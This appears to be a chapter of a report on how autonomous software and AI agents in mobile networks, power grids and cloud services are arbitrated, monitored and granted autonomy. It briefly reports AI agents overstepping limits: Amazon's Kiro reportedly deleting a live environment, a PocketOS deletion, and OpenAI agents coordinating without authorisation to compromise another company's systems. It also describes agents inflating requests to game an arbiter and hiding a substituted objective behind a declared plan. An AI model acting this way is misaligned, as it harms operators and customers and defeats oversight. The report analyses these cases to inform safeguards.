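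The results are much weaker evidence that the conflict between the agents caused the trouble. The latency agent starved slice 2 more often when it ran alone than when both agents ran, and its quota swung more. The cap did not move in the runs with the latency agent alone, because only the energy agent can move it. *Taming the Agentic RAN* never tested the energy agent alone, so the cap might have swung just as much without the latency agent. During the second rise and fall in traffic, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs without an arbiter. Only one of those swings reached the predicted minimum of four blocks.

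Fixed settings did about as well as AURA for slice 2 and better for slice 1. AURA's advantage was a cap about four blocks lower, but the study did not measure how much energy that would save.

Of the 548 proposals that the arbiter rejected, 537 failed the feasibility check and 11 came before the waiting time had passed. None was too small, because the agents moved in steps of two blocks and the minimum was one. The feasibility check therefore seems to account for most of the arbiter's effect. The researchers did not run the arbiter without the waiting time, so nobody knows how much the waiting time added.

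Slice 1's delay did not improve. The simulated radio link was often slower than 18 milliseconds whatever the agents did, so we can infer little about a real network from the high percentages. Still, AURA had the worst figure of the four. With the settings fixed where AURA settled, the delay missed the target 87.0% of the time, which leaves about six percentage points of AURA's figure unexplained. The researchers suggest letting an agent change several settings in one proposal. Starting from quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44, the latency agent could then ask for a quota of 28 and a cap of 46, which is feasible. But that would also let the latency agent decide how much energy the cell uses.

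The proof that the settings eventually settle under AURA is also a sketch. It assumes that any proposal that harms a higher-priority goal would break a feasibility limit. But an agent can breach the delay target by lowering slice 1's quota without going below the minimum. If an agent kept lowering and raising the quota this way, the settings might never settle.

Both agents followed simple rules. The arbiter looks only at proposals, so it can apply the same checks to an LLM agent, but the study did not test how such an agent would respond to repeated rejection.

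### Limits that hold and targets that give way

AURA can only admit or reject. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, describe an arbiter for xApps that works out a compromise itself. The xApps do not propose settings at all. They submit targets, such as a data rate for a certain user, and the arbiter calculates the settings at every step:

1. It considers only settings that obey the physical limits and the operator's rules. The rules include a minimum data rate for protected users and a limit on how far a setting may move in one step.
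2. If it cannot meet all the "hard" targets, it makes the shortfall in the highest priority class as small as possible, then does the same for each lower class in turn.
3. Among the settings that remain, it prefers small shortfalls on "soft" targets and little change from the previous step.

If the calculation is late, the arbiter uses settings that it has already checked, or a cautious baseline.

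Every action is guaranteed to obey the limits, whatever the xApps request, but only if the operator has described the limits correctly and a safe baseline exists at every moment. The simulations left out networks that could not meet the promised minimum rates, but a failed antenna could cause this in a real network. The calculation also treats interference measured one step earlier as current. Xia and colleagues prove that the arbiter respects the priority order, but not that the settings eventually stop changing.

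A simulation of four cells with 20 users tested each method on xApp requests corrupted to varying degrees. The table shows how often each method broke a limit.

| Method | Broke a physical limit | Broke a promised minimum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out requests directly | 85–99% of steps | 30–86% of steps |
| Trim requests to the physical limits | Never | 65–92% of steps |
| xTRUCE | Never | Never |

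Trimming keeps the equipment within its limits but fails to deliver the service the operator promised. An arbiter that checks only for overload would have the same weakness.

On a live radio cell with four 5G devices, xTRUCE again broke no limit, though that test covered only the division of spectrum, not power. Out of 540 calculations, 58 missed the 100-millisecond deadline and another 33 produced no verified result in time, so the cell ran on fallback settings for 17% of the steps. The fallback share was higher in the largest simulation, where the full calculation finished within a second in only 71% of steps. Larger networks may therefore stay safe but run on unoptimised fallback settings more often.

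After each completed calculation, xTRUCE reports which targets it missed, by how much, and which limits prevented it from meeting them. Xia and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.6 an unreachable data rate to pursue and Claude Sonnet 5 an unreachable energy target. With the reports, ChatGPT-5.6 had targets that the network could meet after one round, and Claude Sonnet 5 did after three. Over 16 rounds, ChatGPT-5.6's targets went unmet 24% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5's 29%, compared with 79% and 82% when the models learned only whether they had succeeded. The result shows that the reports led to better-informed requests, but it doesn't show that service improved, because a model can succeed in this test by asking for less.

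The reports could also help an agent exaggerate its needs. xTRUCE minimises the sum of squared shortfalls within a priority class. If two agents in the same class each ask for 8 megabits per second and only 10 are available, each gets 5. If one of them asks for 12 instead, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. The operator fixes the priority classes, so an agent cannot move itself to a higher one, but it can still get more bandwidth by asking for more, leaving less for others in its class.

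### Checking after deployment

xTRUCE does not handle conflicts between rApps, which make slower decisions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN*, built a system that decides which of an operator's new requests to accept and which xApps to run for each. It tries to accept as many as possible while every request already in service keeps its targets.

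One LLM agent compares the requests with a catalogue of xApps and proposes a plan. The system deploys the plan and measures the results, over a two-minute period in the simulated tests. If the results miss any target, a second LLM agent looks for the cause and the first agent tries again, up to ten attempts in all. If every attempt fails, the system goes back to the previous plan and refuses the new requests.

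This approach offers no formal guarantee, and a bad plan affects the network before the system detects it. The simulated tests had ten cases with 29 new requests, six of them impossible to satisfy. With GPT-OSS 120B, the system on average met every accepted target in 9.0 cases, accepted 15.4 requests and used 2.2 attempts per case. The best earlier method met the targets in seven cases but accepted no new requests, and no earlier method accepted more than one. However, the earlier methods had only one attempt, so part of the gain comes from retrying after a failure.

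The diagnosis step helped the weaker model, Qwen 72B, the most. It raised Qwen's accepted requests from 3.2 to 12.8, and GPT-OSS 120B's from 14.2 to 15.4.

The live test shows why checking before deployment may not be enough. One xApp limited a device's data rate, and another was meant to cap its modulation level, which determines how much data each radio signal carries. According to the catalogue, the two xApps controlled different settings and affected different measures, so an arbiter that relied on these declared effects would have admitted both. After deployment, the modulation level stayed at 9 instead of falling to 4, because both xApps wrote to the same control record and the first one erased the cap each time it refreshed its own setting.

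Conflicts can also arise without any shared record. Wadud and colleagues describe two xApps, one that moves users from a crowded cell to its neighbours and another that lowers the power of those neighbours to save energy. Each action may be feasible, but together they leave many of the moved users with a poor signal. To prevent this, an arbiter would need to enforce a minimum signal quality as well as limits on the settings.

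### Does a priority order avoid the choice?

AURA's priority order is itself a crude group utility function. An operator that adopts it is still deciding how the goals compare, and a strict priority order like this one allows no trade-offs between them.

Ruling out settings between those that agents request can exclude the best one. The arbiter in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* can choose any power from the 10 dBm requested by an energy xApp to the 46 dBm requested by a throughput xApp. It maximises total throughput in megabits per second minus w times the power in watts, with w set by the operator. In a simulation of seven cells, the best power was about 29 dBm (0.8 watts) when w was 0.1, 23 dBm (0.2 watts) when w was 1, and 10 dBm (0.01 watts) when w was 5. A strict priority between the two xApps could select only 10 dBm or 46 dBm.

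The study scored each policy by how far it fell short of the best choice, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Always granting the throughput xApp's request scored 0.665, partly because high power interferes with neighbouring cells and can lower the total throughput that the xApp is meant to raise. Always granting the energy xApp's request scored 0.046, not far behind the 0.017 of the arbiter that made trade-offs. How much harm a priority order does depends heavily on which agent comes first. Strict priority did little harm in Xia and colleagues' overload test. Ordinary users' data rates were up to 21.7 megabits per second short of their targets, and putting all the targets in one class improved those rates by at most 0.7.

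Defenders of simple checks reply that an arbiter can guarantee feasibility and, under some conditions, stability, but not the best outcome. Finding the best power requires accurate predictions of what each setting will do. When the simulator behind the trade-off arbiter was wrong about the neighbouring cells' power by 10 decibels, a version that always relied on it achieved about 53 megabits per second. Another version achieved about 64 by comparing predictions with measurements and returning to the best setting already tried when the two diverged. This safeguard still assumes that the simulator is accurate at the start and that the best setting changes slowly. AURA's checks need only addition and a clock, and they stay the same when a vendor replaces an agent.

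However, feasibility and stability are modest goals, because an arbiter could achieve both by rejecting every proposal, as long as conditions stayed the same. In the AURA study, the fixed settings were hard to beat. An operator still needs to measure outcomes to find out whether the agents are worth running. Setting the limits also involves choosing whose interests count, for example by deciding which users get a guaranteed minimum.

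Limits and trade-offs can work together. xTRUCE weighs soft targets against one another, and its tolerance lets a higher class fall slightly short of its best result. Raising the tolerance would let lower classes gain, with a bounded loss for higher ones. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* goes further by choosing a method for each conflict. It can cancel or soften an action, apply a priority rule, or use the Nash product or QACM. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* can also postpone a decision, depending on how reliable its predictions are and how long the conflict has lasted.

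Limits alone rarely narrow the options to one, though. In the radio cell, forbidding any setting that gives the latency agent less than 0.8 rules out only Low, so the operator would still have to choose a formula to decide between High and Medium.

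## What operating experience shows about trust

Programs that act without approval already run parts of power grids, mobile networks and cloud services, but many are conventional automation with no AI. Agents based on language models have a much shorter record in live systems. An operator deciding how much to let these agents do has to rely on a few reviews, official guidance and accounts of failures.

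### What agents may do today

AI in power grids mostly advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes software that can give control-room staff recommendations in real time and leaves the decisions to them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer systems in which a language model interprets an engineer's request and conventional software does the calculations. One of these, GAIA, helps the dispatchers who balance supply and demand but leaves every final decision to them. Another, Grid-Agent, proposes fixes for overloaded lines and poor voltages, tests them in an isolated environment and can undo them.

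Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that these agents are feasible but that nobody has yet shown them to be robust enough for deployment. Most tests used benchmark grids or selected tasks, and they did not fully cover corrupted measurements, outdated maps of the network or failures that spread. Advice carries some risk too. In rare events, GAIA could give the right advice too late or without enough urgency, and a dispatcher under time pressure may follow a wrong recommendation.

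In mobile networks, xApps and rApps can change settings directly, but physical tests of how they conflict have been small. Al-Refai and colleagues find the same gaps in communication networks as in power grids, including inadequate human oversight and no safety guarantees under unfamiliar conditions. They also cite a test of AI-controlled drones in which leading models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for completing missions and for following safety rules. The models' robustness fell by 30% to 40% when the network connection was poor, a condition an agent may face when the network it manages is failing.

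Clouds depend heavily on automation that acts alone, and some engineers have let AI agents change live systems as well.

Official guidance is more cautious than some of this practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Yet according to its introduction, such agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work.

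The Australian Signals Directorate's earlier *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* covers systems that control physical equipment. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, and that operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human involved. Language models typically work in business systems, on data exported from the plant. Some controllers next to the equipment run small trained models that act alone, but only on narrow tasks such as spreading load or keeping a machine in a known safe state.

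### What grid agents do well

The best results come from agents that leave the arithmetic to other software. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) build agents this way in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. The language model interprets the engineer's request and chooses a tool, a trusted program does the calculation, and a separate check tests the result against physical and operating limits. If the result fails, the agent tries again a limited number of times or reports that it has no answer.

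In one case study, the agent scheduled the charging of electric cars. It matched the best schedule a standard optimisation program could find, and it reduced the energy that drivers needed but did not receive by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a language model working alone. In another, an agent responded to events that push a grid outside its limits, such as the loss of a power line. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3%.

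The agent deserves only part of the credit for the charging result, because the optimisation program would have found the same schedule without it. The agent's contribution is that people can ask for a schedule in ordinary language. The repair result is closer to what control room staff might want. An agent that leaves 22 of 39 cases unrepaired is not ready to act alone, but it could save engineers a lot of work, since a simulator can quickly confirm whether a proposed repair succeeds. Iberdrola's agents divided the work with engineers in a similar way in 1994.

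### How AWS's automation emptied its own address record

On 19 October 2025, a database called DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. The outage disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that maintain DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. Each entry lists the machines that should receive requests, and the list has to change as machines fail or AWS adds new ones. A program called the Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a plan that specifies which machines to use and each one's share of the traffic. Three programs called Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, apply the plans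 independently, so updates continue if one Enactor fails.

Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. Here is how those two rules combined:

1. Enactor A ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying its updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picked up the newest plan and quickly applied it to every address.
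4. As B began its clean-up, A finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A's check had been correct when A made it, but was now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was many generations old.

The deleted plan was by then the one in use, so DynamoDB's address record became empty. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the record after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

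The wider disruption lasted almost twelve hours longer. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one regularly, and many leases had expired during the outage. When it tried to renew them all, the work took so long that renewals timed out, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually ended the cycle by limiting new requests and restarting selected machines.

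New virtual servers then started up before their network connections were ready. A health checker found them unreachable and removed working equipment from service, then restored it when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checker, and its delays triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers stopped the removals at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal.

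None of these programs was an AI model, but like agents, the Enactors act without approval for each step. The programs had one owner and no conflicting goals, so a better group utility function would not have prevented the failure. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans are both sensible rules. The failure came from the delay between A's check and its action, and from the assumption built into B that an old plan could not be in use. Running three independent Enactors meant that one breakdown would not stop the updates, but it also made this conflict possible.

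A could have repeated its check at the moment it changed the record, or the clean-up could have refused to delete any plan in use. An arbiter could also have enforced the rule that DynamoDB's record must never be empty. The database would then probably have stayed reachable through an older list of machines. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the conflict and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

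Replacing such programs with language models could make the timing problem worse, because a model's information has more time to go out of date if the model takes seconds to respond. But a capable AI agent might have noticed the empty record and restored it, which AWS's automation could not do.

### Single agents with broad access

A 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025 involved an AI agent, but the Financial Times and Amazon disagree about its cause. According to GeekWire's account of the newspaper's report, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter and quoted a senior AWS employee, who called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. The Decoder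 adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators and that nobody else had to review their changes.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited. Only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was affected, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company has since required peer review for access to live systems.

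The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since the permissions may have been too broad and Kiro may also have made a bad choice within them. Amazon's reply does not mention the reported decision to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but we don't know whether a person would do it as often. To find out, we would need the rates of harmful changes by agents and by engineers with equal access, and neither account gives them.

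Outsiders know much more about the October outage than about the Kiro interruption because AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers. Its internal report on the Kiro interruption never became public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The argument resumed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

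In April 2026, an AI agent was also responsible for a deletion at the company PocketOS. The Kiro and PocketOS incidents each involved a single agent, so they are reasons to restrict what an agent can delete but provide little evidence about how groups behave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test coordinated without authorisation and compromised another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

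### Why operators automate anyway

A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, too many for people to keep up to date. Approving every change by hand would also be impractical in a mobile network, where an agent that acts every five seconds, like those in the AURA study, can make 720 proposals an hour. A person who spends a minute on each can review only 60. In a power grid, staff have to respond quickly to changes in demand and generation, so ERCOT wants software that helps them decide faster.

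People make the same kinds of mistakes as programs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes a February 2017 outage that began when an employee tried to remove a few servers from a storage service. The employee had permission and was following an established procedure, but mistyped part of the command and removed more servers than intended. A limit on how many servers one command can remove would protect against both careless people and faulty agents.

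However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. In October 2025, AWS needed engineers who understood systems that normally ran without them and who could improvise when no recovery procedure existed. The agencies also advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. The alternative to an AI agent is often a conventional program rather than a person, such as the simple scheduler that outperformed groups of language models in the two-server test.

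### What would justify more autonomy

Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on the cost of its mistakes compared with the cost of review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, that a reviewer catches 80% of those, and that review costs €50 per action in staff time and delay. If a harmful action can be quickly undone and costs only €1,000, review prevents an average of €0.80 in losses per action, which is less than it costs. If the action is irreversible and costs €1 million, review prevents an average of €800 in losses per action. Review breaks even when a harmful action costs €62,500.

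The agent could take the €1 million actions alone only if its error rate fell below one in 16,000. Supporting that figure would take about 48,000 independent tests without a harmful action, and the tests would have to resemble real operation. For rare, severe failures, making actions reversible is therefore usually more practical than trying to prove that the agent is reliable enough.

It is harder to judge whether an action can be undone when several agents share a system. An Enactor can normally undo the replacement of a DNS plan by applying another plan, but after B's clean-up no Enactor could do so. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying each action by its likelihood, impact and reversibility, and having people rather than the agent decide which actions need approval. This is good advice for a single agent, but in a group the classification also has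 to cover what other agents may have done just before. An assessor who considered one action at a time would probably have rated the deletion of an old plan as low-risk.

Permissions limit the damage when that judgement is wrong. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving each agent only the access its task requires, issuing temporary credentials for powerful actions and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. A group also needs a joint limit, because three agents that may each take 10% of the servers offline can together take 30% offline.

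The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-risk ones. As with voting, this helps little if the agents make the same mistakes, which copies of one model may well do. An operator should therefore measure how often their mistakes coincide before treating their approvals as independent.

Monitoring should measure the infrastructure itself, through systems whose logs the agents cannot alter. An agent's account of its plan is not enough. In a simulation reported in *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a controller kept to its declared type of plan while a substituted objective increased the voltage shortfall 2.68 times. Monitors also have to be quick. During the October outage, AWS's monitoring detected the load-balancer problem 82 minutes after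 customers' connection errors began. The health checker showed that a monitor that can remove equipment from service also needs limits.

Realistic tests should include the conditions that caused trouble at AWS, such as long delays between a check and an action, and the rush of work after a service recovers. AWS had already tested its server-management system at large scale, but after these problems it began building extra tests of the recovery process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in live operation.

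Someone also has to be responsible for the group as a whole. When every agent has followed its own rules, each vendor can reasonably say that its product worked. Al-Refai and colleagues find that studies of grid agents rarely specify who is responsible, who approved an action or how to record a human override. A named person needs the authority to stop all the agents, and a way to run the service without them. AWS could switch off its DNS automation worldwide because it owned every part. Companies that share a mast would have to agree in their contract who can switch off all the agents.

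The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures. For a group of agents that manages a shared battery, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agents may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Propose when to charge and discharge; staff make the changes | Proposals do better than the existing controller, including on days with faults |
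| Act after approval | Carry out changes that staff accept | Staff find few harmful proposals, and the operator has practised undoing changes |
| Act alone within limits | Make small, reversible changes under a joint cap | Independent measurements stay within limits through peaks, communication delays and the loss of an agent |
| Act alone with wider limits | Make larger changes, with approval for any that are hard to undo | Regular retests, and an immediate return to an earlier stage after a serious failure |

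The operator should also move the group back a stage when it adds an agent, replaces a model or widens a permission, because the earlier evidence came from the group as it was before the change.
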